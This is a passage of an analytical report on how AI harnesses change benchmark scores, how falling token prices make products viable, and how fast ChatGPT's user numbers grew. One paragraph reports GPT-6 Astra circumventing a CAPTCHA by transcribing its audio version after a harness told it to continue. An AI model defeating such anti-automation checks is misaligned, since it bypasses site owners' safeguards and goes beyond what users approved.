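Davidson and colleagues say they have little confidence in any single estimate but think the estimates are informative together. The models are now old, and many were small. Researchers who invent a technique tend to publish the tests on which it works, which probably makes the typical gain look larger than it is. It's also unclear whether gains multiply when developers combine techniques.

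The survey provides narrower evidence of elicitation overhangs than its headline finding suggests, because most of the techniques with an estimate involve some further training, either of the model or of a second model that judges its answers. Only few-shot prompting, chain of thought and the LATS harness needed no further training. All three had gains of more than 9, but they also made the model more expensive to run, which matters to anyone who wants to sell a product that uses them.

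### The same model in different harnesses

By 2026 researchers were running the experiments that Davidson and colleagues had lacked, mostly on agent harnesses. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models in three harnesses on 139 GAIA questions, with three attempts per question. In the simplest harness, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In the second, it plans the job, does it and reviews the result in separate roles. In the third, it writes a complete plan before it can use any tools.

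The largest difference for a single model was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. That figure leaves out runs that a software fault spoiled, and the difference is 14 points if those runs count as failures. GPT-5.5 varied much less, by 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones.

These differences may not come entirely from how the harnesses organise the work. The simplest harness had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning to control costs, and a harness that tells a model to plan may help less when reasoning is on and the model would plan anyway. Even equally good harnesses would show some gap, since the best of three scores is nearly always above the worst.

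In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) tested two models on 50 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench Pro benchmark, using three free coding harnesses. Success rates differed little between harnesses, but costs differed greatly.

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus: tasks solved | Qwen: tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: tasks solved | MiniMax: tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
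| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

With 50 tasks, each task is worth 2 points, so even the 8-point difference for MiniMax could be chance. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens as Goose with both models. It took only slightly more turns, so most of the extra tokens probably came from sending the model more text at each turn. At $3 per million tokens, a solved task with Qwen would cost about 8 cents in Goose and $3.44 in OpenCode. The real difference in price may be smaller, because providers often charge less for text that the model has already processed. Still, a company that sells an agent for a fixed monthly fee could make money with Goose and lose it with OpenCode, although the model solves about the same number of tasks in both.

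The newest models' success can also vary greatly with the harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) tested five models in each of four harnesses on three benchmarks. It also tested Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, for a total of 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. On the 63 tasks it used from Terminal-Bench 4, Opus 5 solved 57% in the OpenHands harness and 30% in PI, while Astra solved 49% in OpenHands and 60% in PI. A buyer's choice between the two models could therefore depend on which harness was used to compare them.

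Neither company's own harness was always the best for its model. Opus 5 got its highest score with Claude Code on two of the three benchmarks, but on Terminal-Bench 4 it scored 8 points higher with OpenHands. Astra never got its highest score with Codex. Some product overhang may remain even where a model's maker sells a harness for it. However, Li and colleagues ran each combination only once per task, so small differences could be due to chance.

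Judging by the logs, the results of these runs depend a lot on what happens after a mistake. PI's command line has no default time limit, so if a program hangs, the model waits until the task's deadline and gets no sign that anything is wrong. Astra often set a time limit itself. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, once caused a graphics program to hang in PI and failed the task. In another harness, it made the same mistake, but got a timeout message after five minutes, worked out the cause and passed.

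One case also shows why a company might not want to release everything a model can do. In three harnesses, Astra reached a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs, and asked the user to complete it. Two harnesses ended the task there, but the third sent a standard message telling the model to continue. Astra then installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the test and passed. The weights were the same in all three runs, so the model had the ability all along, but stopping to ask was arguably the better behaviour.

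### More reliable, or able to do more?

A new harness can raise a score by making a model succeed more often on tasks it already sometimes solves, or by letting it solve tasks it never solved before. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, call the first elicitation and the second expansion. (This is a narrower use of "elicitation" than in "elicitation overhang", which covers both, since neither needs new weights.)

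A new harness can make a model more reliable at tasks it already solves sometimes, or it can let the model solve new ones. For example, a model that solves six of ten tasks half the time and never solves the other four scores 30% with one attempt per task and about 60% with many. A new harness that makes it solve those six every time raises the single-attempt score to 60%, but further attempts add nothing. A harness that lets it solve each of the ten tasks 60% of the time gives the same single-attempt score, but nearly 100% with many attempts. Kim and colleagues distinguished these two kinds of improvement using pass@*k*, the measure that Chen and colleagues had used for Codex.

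In one study, Claude Opus 5 repeatedly rewrote a smaller model's harness after examining that model's failures. One test was predicting the criminal charges in 100 legal cases. The new harness raised the single-attempt score of GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, by 25 points, putting it 16 points ahead of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B in the old harness. With 64 attempts at each case, however, the small model solved 56 cases in the new harness and 53 in the old one, while the large model solved 60. About 21 of the 25 points came from cases that the small model had already sometimes solved with the old harness.

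The expansion was clearer where the model could look things up. For a question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, the old harness repeated the original question as its second search and never found the article about the producer in 128 attempts. The new harness searched for a name that had come up in the first search, and the model answered correctly 122 times. Such gains were too rare to change the overall result for hard questions. With 128 attempts at each question, Qwen3-8B solved about 71% of them in the old harness and 71% to 73% in two new ones, while the larger Qwen3-32B solved 78% in the old harness. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 41 hard questions, so the two models differed by two or three questions.

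Better reliability may be exactly what a product needs. As with Codex, a customer usually can't pick the right answer out of 64, so a higher single-attempt score can end a product overhang even if the model can do nothing new. Better reliability matters less to a researcher who hopes that harnesses will let small models replace large ones on the hardest problems. On this evidence, that seems unlikely, although the study covered only small, open models and a few kinds of task.

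### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The largest recent harness effect in a leading model was measured on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with people. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, uses its standard harness for every company's models. In that harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down from one move to the next. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves, and it summarises a long conversation instead of dropping the beginning. OpenAI designed these features for its models.

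The 62.7% and 99.9% are Astra's best scores in each harness, reached at different reasoning settings. At the highest setting, it scored 62.7% and 98.6%. With reasoning switched off, it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. Since that presumably left little private reasoning to keep, most of the 61-point difference probably came from how the adapter handled the conversation. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting.

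OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July. On the benchmark's public games, it raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% by keeping the model's reasoning and summarising old messages. OpenAI's explanation was that Sol had been working out each game again after every move in the standard harness. OpenAI had a commercial interest in a better score, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support this explanation.

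This wasn't much of a product overhang, because ChatGPT and Codex already used both features. The standard harness understated what OpenAI's customers could get from the model, although it remains useful for comparing companies under equal conditions. Other products could have a real overhang, since OpenAI still had to advise developers to switch to the API that keeps reasoning. Comparing scores from different harnesses can also exaggerate how much the models improved. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many people, including its own reporters, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness.

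### Do harness effects shrink as models improve?

Cherny's experience suggests that the gains from a better harness shrink as models improve, since he expects the next model to wipe out most of them. mini-SWE-agent's good results with a very simple loop also support this, as does the fact that harnesses have the largest effects in small models. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) tested a model small enough to run on a laptop. It scored 0.821 out of 1 in their own harness and 0.271 in the best of three others, where it often gave up within two minutes. Wang and Huang designed both the winning harness and the tasks, so the difference may be smaller elsewhere.

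Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but the results did not support this. Li and colleagues' scores don't show a steady decline in this dependence either. The table gives the difference, in points, between each model's best and worst scores across the four harnesses they used for every model.

| Model | TUA-Bench | ALE-CLI | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
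| Claude Opus 5 | 7 | 10 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 14 | 16 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 10 | 6 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores on Terminal-Bench 4 differ the least between harnesses, but only because it solved fewer than one task in ten in every harness. A harness can't make much difference to tasks that are far too hard for the model, or to those it almost always gets right. The AutoGPT arithmetic, in which a single error ruins the job, shows why. The table gives the share of jobs that two models would finish before and after a better harness prevents 40% of their errors.

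| Model | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker (5% errors per step) | 36% → 54% | 0.6% → 5% |
| Stronger (1% errors per step) | 82% → 89% | 37% → 55% |

The harness is equally good in every case, but it helps the weaker model more on the short job and the stronger model more on the long job. A researcher who tested only short jobs would conclude that harnesses matter less as models improve, and one who tested only long jobs would conclude the opposite. Starace's results roughly follow this pattern. Excluding the spoiled runs, the harness changed Opus 4.7's score by only 3 points on the easier questions but by 28 on the harder ones.

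Harness effects therefore probably shrink on any particular task as models get better at it. But there is no good evidence yet that they shrink on the hardest jobs models can sometimes do, which developers of new products tend to try next.

How much help a model needs from a harness also depends on what the harness does. Models have learned to reason in steps without being prompted to, and some now set their own time limits, so they need less help of that kind. But a better model still can't recover reasoning that the harness has deleted or open a file that the harness blocks. On ARC-AGI-3, changing how the harness handled memory raised Sol's score by 25 points and that of Astra, the stronger model, by 37, although the two figures come from different sets of games.

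## Falling inference prices and the products they made possible

Token prices have fallen a lot since GPT-3, so it matters less to a company if a harness uses many tokens. Lower prices can turn an ability that models already have into a product, but only for some kinds of use.

### When a use pays for itself

Suppose one use of a model is worth *V* to the customer and takes *N* tokens at a price of *p* each. Checking and correcting the result costs the customer *C*, mostly in time. The customer will pay at most *V* − *C*, and the seller has to charge more than *N* × *p*. A fee that suits both exists only if

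*V* > *N* × *p* + *C*.

The token price therefore has to be below (*V* − *C*)/*N*, ignoring the seller's other costs, such as staff. A price cut makes a new product possible only if it takes the price from above that level to below it.

Chat is a simple case. Output at the level of GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, which cites Stanford University's AI Index. At the 2022 price, a question and answer totaling 1,000 tokens would cost 2 cents, so a service handling a billion such exchanges a week would pay $20 million a week, or about $1 billion a year. At the 2024 price, it would pay $70,000 a week, or less than $4 million a year. Only a company with very generous investors could give the service away at the 2022 price, but many start-ups could afford to do so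 at the 2024 price.

Some uses were worth paying for long before prices fell. At GPT-3's price of $60 per million tokens, 1,000 tokens of advertising copy cost 6 cents, a tiny fraction of a copywriter's fee, so Jasper could sell copy in 2021. Price falls matter most for uses worth only a few cents each, such as summarising every email a person receives.

Falling inference prices matter least where checking is expensive. In the AutoGPT example, an agent needed about 13 runs, costing $187 in tokens, to finish one job. If the user also spends ten minutes, worth $5, checking whether each run worked, that adds about $65 to each finished job, even if tokens are free.

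### OpenAI's price cuts of 2022 and 2023

On 1 September 2022, OpenAI cut the price of Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, from $60 to $20 per million tokens (OpenAI, 2022). Prices for the smaller versions fell by half to two-thirds. OpenAI said it had made the models more efficient to run. Competition may also have contributed. According to The Decoder, a company called Eteria was promising access to a rival model, BLOOM, at $40 per million tokens.

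The next large price cut came in March 2023, when OpenAI offered developers gpt-3.5-turbo. According to Willison, in *OpenAI*, it cost a tenth as much as text-davinci-003, until then the most powerful GPT-3 model. In *ChatGPT's API is So Good and Cheap*, Willison quotes the programmer Max Woolf, who thought a business could hardly justify starting with anything else and didn't envy start-ups that mainly sold generated text. A price cut that makes new products possible can also ruin existing ones by letting competitors in.

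Epoch AI has published prices that show the fall from $20 to $0.07. For each date, the table lists the cheapest model that scored at least as well as GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Date | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | $20.00 |
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | $2.00 |
| November 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, newer version | $0.75 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
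| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | $0.10 |
| October 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | $0.07 |

Each row is a different model, so by the fixed-weights test, this series shows developers releasing new models that matched earlier ones at a lower price, rather than an old model's abilities becoming affordable. The September 2022 cut is a cleaner case because OpenAI lowered the price of models it was already selling.

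Price cuts to existing models now seem to be small or rare. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracked the list prices of individual models from January 2025 to July 2026 and found that they fell by only about 7% a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) found just one case in its data of a company changing the price of a proprietary model after release. Developers who find an ability too expensive therefore usually have to wait for another model that offers it at a lower price.

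### Was price the trigger?

ChatGPT came out three months after the September cut, but price probably didn't decide its timing. OpenAI launched it free, and the highest guess in the staff's bet was 100,000 users in the first week. If each of them had ten exchanges of 1,000 tokens, the week would have cost $20,000 at the September price or $60,000 at the old one, either of which OpenAI could easily have paid.

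GitHub Copilot also went on sale before it was profitable. Microsoft was reportedly losing more than $20 per user a month on it while charging $10, according to a February 2026 column by Gautam Mukunda in News India Times. Mukunda doesn't say where the figure comes from. If it is right, Copilot cost more than $30 per user a month to run, and that cost had to fall by at least two-thirds for Microsoft to break even. A rich company can launch at a loss and wait for costs to fall, much as Cherny advises founders to build for the next model, but a small company may have to delay its launch until they do.

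The makers of the best-known products mostly credit something other than lower prices. Friedman credits the interface for Copilot's success, while Simons credits more accurate models for Bolt.new. VentureBeat expected the September 2022 cut to matter a great deal to companies building on GPT-3, but that was a prediction. Woolf's comment is better evidence that a cut changed what made sense to build, although he wasn't describing a finished product that had been held back by price. On this evidence, price was one condition among several. It probably affected who could offer a product, and how long they could give it away, more than when the first one appeared.

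### Why estimates of the fall differ

Published estimates of how fast prices are falling range from less than twofold to several hundredfold a year. Epoch AI's median is 50-fold. A later Epoch report, *The Plunging Price of Thought* by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, puts the fall at about 13-fold, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*.

| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Fall per year |
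|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Lowest price per token at a given benchmark score, without reasoning models | 2021 to early 2025 | 50-fold (range 9 to 900) |
| Emberson and Roodman | Lowest cost of a given benchmark result, including the number of tokens | From 2023 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a given score, including the number of tokens | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
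| Zhu | List price per token across the market, adjusted for quality | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their figure is lower than Epoch's. One is that they multiplied the price per token by the number of tokens each model used, and recent models use more. This probably explains only part of the difference. When Epoch calculated six of its trends both ways, the largest gap was between a 400-fold fall per token and a 200-fold fall per evaluation.

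They also left out the years before April 2024, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. Epoch, however, found faster declines in the later period. Its median price decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold when it used only data from January 2024 onwards.

Their third reason, that they had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark, is more convincing. Epoch sometimes fitted a trend to only four models. One such trend is for the price of matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. That price fell from $6 to $0.18 in under eight months, about 33-fold. Epoch's trend expresses this as 400-fold a year, but nobody knows whether the price would have kept falling at that pace. Even with more models, Gundlach and colleagues' estimates are imprecise. Their central estimate for GPQA Diamond is 5.3-fold, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.4 to 11.5, and their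 few data points on coding are compatible with no fall at all.

How fast prices fall also depends on how new the ability is. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of a new record result falls by about 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter after two years, which would be about 75-fold and 5-fold if sustained for a year. They suggest that the first company to offer an ability can charge extra for it until competitors catch up.

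Zhu's estimate is the lowest partly because it covers the whole market, while the others follow the cheapest or most efficient models. Zhu combined many benchmarks into one ability score per model and fitted an equation of the form

log(price) = *a* + *b* × ability + *d*,

where *d* is a separate number for each month. If *d* falls, a model of the same ability costs less than it did the month before. It fell by 0.51 a year in logarithms, which is a price fall of about 40%. Average list prices actually rose slightly over the period, so the whole decline came from better models going on sale at similar prices. Half of it happened in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini arrived, and there was none between January and July 2026.

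Other reasonable methods give falls of 29% to 59% a year. Zhu got the 29% figure by leaving out six benchmarks whose questions some models may have seen in training. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports that prices fall 47% a year for the cheapest class of models (halving every 1.10 years) and 36% a year for the middle class (halving every 1.55 years).

Product planners need to know the cost of a finished job, but there is little evidence on it. Zhu's first version, from August 2026, included a result for the price of a completed task, but the revised version withdraws it. Zhu had taken the number of tokens each model needs per task from a single set of measurements in the summer of 2026 and applied it to every earlier month. The data were therefore consistent with either a rise or a fall in the price per task. Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold fall does account for the number of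 tokens used, but on benchmark questions, which are much shorter than most paid work.

Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the causes of the fall. They assumed that the price of open-weight models, which anyone can run, stays close to the cost of computing, and they attributed any faster fall in the price of other models to shrinking profit margins. On GPQA Diamond, the 5.3-fold annual fall divides into factors of about 3.2 from better methods, 1.4 from cheaper hardware and 1.2 from competition. On a set of maths problems, where the total fall was 11.7-fold, competition accounts for a factor of about 2.5.

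### Cheaper tokens, larger bills

A given score has become cheaper to reach, but running the top-scoring model has become 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better result takes a hundred times as many, that result still costs ten times more. Reasoning models and agents use many more tokens than a simple chatbot. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, an earlier version of the puzzle benchmark.

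In the viability condition, the number of tokens per task (*N*) has grown faster than the price per token (*p*) has fallen. A chat exchange of 1,000 tokens cost 2 cents in 2022, or $20 per million tokens. The bookkeeping agent reads 10 million tokens, which costs $30 at $3 per million. That is 1,500 times as much as the chat exchange, even though the price per token is 85% lower. The agent is still viable if a client will pay $100 for the work.

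A job that uses many tokens is a poor fit for a flat monthly fee. *The Drugs Are Taking Hold* (DSHR, 2025) quotes Ethan Ding on a start-up whose customers won't pay more than $20 a month. At $3 per million tokens, $20 buys about 6,700 chat exchanges but only two-thirds of one bookkeeping job. Mukunda's column says that OpenAI's customers used 320 times as many tokens in 2025. If prices had fallen tenfold over the same period, those customers' bills would have risen 32-fold. The usage figure is second-hand and doesn't separate longer jobs from more jobs.

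Researchers disagree about whether this burden will last. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning mainly teaches models to make good use of longer outputs, so users must pay for more tokens on every job to benefit. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, and that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. Epoch's reply seems right for a job that stays the same, but it is less reassuring for a company whose customers always want the newest model, because each new model can bring the high cost back.

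Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has added cost to the time horizon measure. Its "affordable" 50% horizon is the longest task length at which a model's chance of success, multiplied by its chance of staying within a cost limit, is at least 50%. If a model succeeds at 70% of tasks of some length and stays within the limit on 80%, the product is 56%, so that length qualifies. The affordable horizon doubles at similar rates whether the limit is strict or loose, which suggests that rising costs have not cancelled out the gains in ability. The measure leaves out the cost of checking the model's work.

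By June 2026 some companies were rationing tokens. Semafor reported that harnesses worked better with the most advanced models and that results improved as companies used more tokens, although in 2025 small models trained for specific tasks had looked likely to handle much of the work. Semafor thought a 10% to 20% performance advantage was worth the extra cost to fast-moving companies, but perhaps not to slower ones. Jay Parikh, a Microsoft executive, told Semafor that "just generating a lot of code doesn't do anything". Companies can measure *N* × *p* from their bills much more easily than they can measure *V*.

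Mint reported in October 2026 that businesses with mounting AI costs had realised they didn't need the most advanced model for most tasks, and were increasingly using low-cost open-weight models from China for some work. Stanford HAI (2026) says the leading models' ratings were so close by March that developers were under more pressure to compete on cost and reliability.

PYMNTS reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen their prices within six weeks. In the autumn, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to Zvi's *AI #188*. OpenAI presented Sol as nearly as good as the much more expensive Astra. Zvi's *AI #189* lists Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens.

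At those input prices, reading the bookkeeper's 10 million tokens would cost $20 with Sol and $1 with Haiku. If the bookkeeper's time is worth $30 an hour, the $19 saving pays for 38 minutes of extra checking. Haiku is the better choice only if finding and correcting its additional mistakes takes less time than that.

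## ChatGPT's user numbers and whether they show fast diffusion

ChatGPT was free to try, and two months after its release analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) reported the estimate, along with UBS's view that no consumer application had ever grown so fast. A chart that compares ChatGPT's first two months with the early years of Instagram, Netflix and others has since circulated widely as evidence that people are adopting AI at record speed.

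### How UBS reached 100 million

The estimate is partly based on data from Similarweb, which measures website traffic. *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) reports that UBS counted 123 million unique visitors in January 2023, 116% more than in December, which implies about 57 million in December. An average of 13 million people visited each day. Similarweb's *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits* (2023) adds that traffic had been growing by 3.4% a day, fast enough to double every three weeks.

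UBS was therefore counting visitors to a web page. Some of them will have seen only a notice that the service was overloaded, as it often was that month. OpenAI uses a stricter measure in its published statistics, counting people as active only if they have sent a message in the past seven days.

OpenAI's headline figures count weekly users. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, lists the ones the company has published. The last column below is calculated from those figures.

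| Date | Weekly users | Added per month since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million | |
| August 2024 | 200 million | 11 million |
| December 2024 | 300 million | 25 million |
| February 2025 | 400 million | 50 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million | 50 million |
| February 2026 | over 900 million | 25 million |
| August 2026 | over 1 billion | 17 million |
| September–October 2026 | 1.2 billion | 100 million |

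The last figure comes from Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products. IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) reports that he gave it on 2 November and said ChatGPT had gained 200 million users in two months.

### Monthly and weekly counts

Anyone who uses ChatGPT in a given week also counts as a user that month, so a monthly count is at least as high as a weekly one. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) says the ChatGPT app reached a billion monthly users in May 2026, three months before ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users. Google's Gemini app also has a billion users, but TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* notes that Google counts them monthly, so that figure is not directly comparable with ChatGPT's weekly count.

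Other figures are even less precise. In April 2025 Altman said at a TED event that "something like 10% of the world" used OpenAI's systems a lot, and Fortune (2025) converted this to about 800 million users. OpenAI's latest weekly count at the time, from the end of March, was 500 million, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion*. The venture capitalist Mary Meeker then called "800 million users in 17 months" unprecedented in a report, according to Slashdot's *AI's Adoption and Growth Truly is 'Unprecedented'*. But ChatGPT had been out for well over two years by then. The 17 months began only in about November 2023, when it already had 100 million weekly users.

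The choice of starting date also affects the figures for older companies. AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports that Facebook took six years to reach a billion users, while The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* gives eight and a half. The eight and a half years start from Facebook's launch in 2004, and the six years fit a start in 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public. Both comparisons understate ChatGPT's lead because Facebook's billion counted monthly users and ChatGPT's counted weekly users, although far more people were online by 2026.

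### The case for fast diffusion

In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, OpenAI executive Fidji Simo calls ChatGPT "the fastest growing consumer product in history", citing its growth to 800 million weekly users in under three years. Simo says people are adopting it faster than they adopted the internet, mobile phones and social platforms, but acknowledges that models can do far more than most people experience day to day.

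Independent surveys support part of her claim. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed a representative sample of Americans aged 18 to 64 since August 2024. Nearly 40% had used generative AI by that month, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024), whereas the internet had reached 20% after two years and the personal computer after three. The share has since risen to 54.6%, according to *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025), and to 62% in May 2026, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

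*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) measures the adoption of each technology from the release of its first mass-market product. This is a sensible way to compare how quickly people take up products, but it leaves out any wait for the product. Measured from June 2020, when OpenAI opened the GPT-3 API, generative AI took four years to reach 40% adoption, not 21 months. Most people could also use ChatGPT on a device they already owned, while the first users of personal computers had to buy a computer.

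Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) argues from revenue, which reflects both how many people use AI and how much they use it. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $13 billion in August 2025 and growing about 4.3-fold a year, and Epoch thinks anyone would have "a really hard time" calling this slow. Revenue measures use that customers value enough to pay for. But it can rise quickly without AI reaching many more people, because a firm whose programmers run agents all night can spend as much as thousands of ordinary subscribers.

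### Narayanan and Kapoor's objections

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor call the 100-million chart perhaps the most misleading "rapid adoption" meme. They argue more generally that deployment is not diffusion. For example, an American Medical Association survey found that most doctors use AI, but it counted transcribing dictated notes as use. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

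They also object to the choice of apps in the chart. Instagram, Facebook and Twitter are of little use until a person's friends join, so they tend to grow slowly at first. Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix started with a small catalogue and charged a subscription. The chart also omits Pokémon Go and Threads, which grew as fast as ChatGPT or faster. Meta launched Threads to existing Instagram users, and it turned out to be "something of a dud".

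This is a good argument against treating the chart as a sign that the usual barriers to diffusion have fallen, but ChatGPT's growth is still real. A product spreads faster when it is free, requires no installation, and is useful even to someone with no friends on it. Offering such a product is part of what OpenAI got right.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that two months is too short for people to change how they work, so the chart mostly shows curious people trying something they had heard about. They say growth slowed once those people had tried it, and that a year later ChatGPT had apparently grown only from 100 million users to 200 million.

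### Did growth slow?

That comparison sets UBS's monthly estimate against one of OpenAI's weekly counts. UBS gave no weekly figure for January 2023, but it estimated an average of 13 million visitors a day. The number in an average week must therefore lie between 13 million, if the same people came every day, and 91 million, if nobody came twice.

Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about 2023. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users that November. If it averaged more than about 17 million weekly users in January, it gained users more slowly over the next ten months than in its first two. The January average was probably higher than that, because 17 million is close to the bottom of the possible range. But the November count was higher than any possible January average, so the curious visitors didn't leave en masse, as Threads' users did.

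The slowdown that Narayanan and Kapoor described did happen, but it ended a year before they published their objection. Over that year, ChatGPT grew from 200 million weekly users to about 700 million. By then it was adding some 50 million a month, possibly more than at launch.

A second slowdown began soon afterwards, and ChatGPT took ten months to go from 800 million users to a billion. PYMNTS, citing The Information, says OpenAI reached a billion seven months later than planned and attributes the slower growth to a backlash against GPT-5 and to competition. Some of the missing growth went to Google. Epoch AI found that Gemini's monthly users rose by about 30% between August and November 2025, while ChatGPT's rose by 5%.

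The jump to 1.2 billion followed changes to the free product. In August 2026 OpenAI removed the limits on text messages for free accounts and gave them a newer default model, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*. The timing suggests that these changes attracted users, but students returning to their courses in September may also have contributed, since ChatGPT's users are young.

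### More users, or more use?

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) uses browsing records from a panel of households to separate growth in the number of ChatGPT users from growth in how much each one uses it. ChatGPT sessions per household, averaged over the whole panel, tripled between October 2024 and July 2025. The share of households using ChatGPT grew to about 2.3 times its earlier level, and the average number of sessions among those households rose by about 30%. The increase in the share of households accounts for 65.5% of the growth in sessions, the increase in sessions per user household for 14.9%, and the interaction between them for the rest.

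OpenAI's data look more favourable. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The finding about tasks is weak, because OpenAI counts every kind of task a person has ever tried, so the number cannot fall. ChatGPT also improved in those six months, so people may have sent more messages because the product was better rather than because they had learned to use it.

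Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, and that the share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70%. Work messages also increased, but more slowly.

### How much AI people use at work

Bick, Blandin and Deming also ask employees how much of their working time involves generative AI and how much time it saves them. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the survey results up to the second quarter of 2026. The table shows these results alongside ChatGPT's growth over a similar period.

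| Measure | Third quarter of 2024 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users, worldwide | 200 million | 1 billion (August) | 5-fold |
| US employees who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% (second quarter) | 1.4-fold |
| US working hours in which people used it | 4.1% | 6.3% (second quarter) | 1.5-fold |
| US working hours it saved | 1.6% | 2.2% (second quarter) | 1.4-fold |

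The rows are not strictly comparable, because ChatGPT has grown fastest outside the United States. By late 2025 it had more than twice as many users in India as in the United States, according to Epoch AI. Still, a fivefold rise in users worldwide came with a much smaller change in how Americans work.

The share of hours also seems to be rising more slowly. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, which publishes the survey, put it at 5.7% in August 2025, according to The National. The share rose by 1.6 points in about a year, then by 0.6 points in the following nine months or so.

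Reported time saved per user barely changed between 2024 and 2026, although models improved enormously. In 2024, hours saved were 1.6% of all working hours and 28.2% of employees were weekly users, so the average user saved about 5.7% of their working time, assuming that users work average hours. The same calculation for 2026 gives 5.6%. Both are about two and a quarter hours in a 40-hour week. On these figures, the whole increase in time saved came from more people using AI. However, newer users may be less skilled or have less suitable jobs, which would hide gains among earlier users, and people may misjudge how much time they save.

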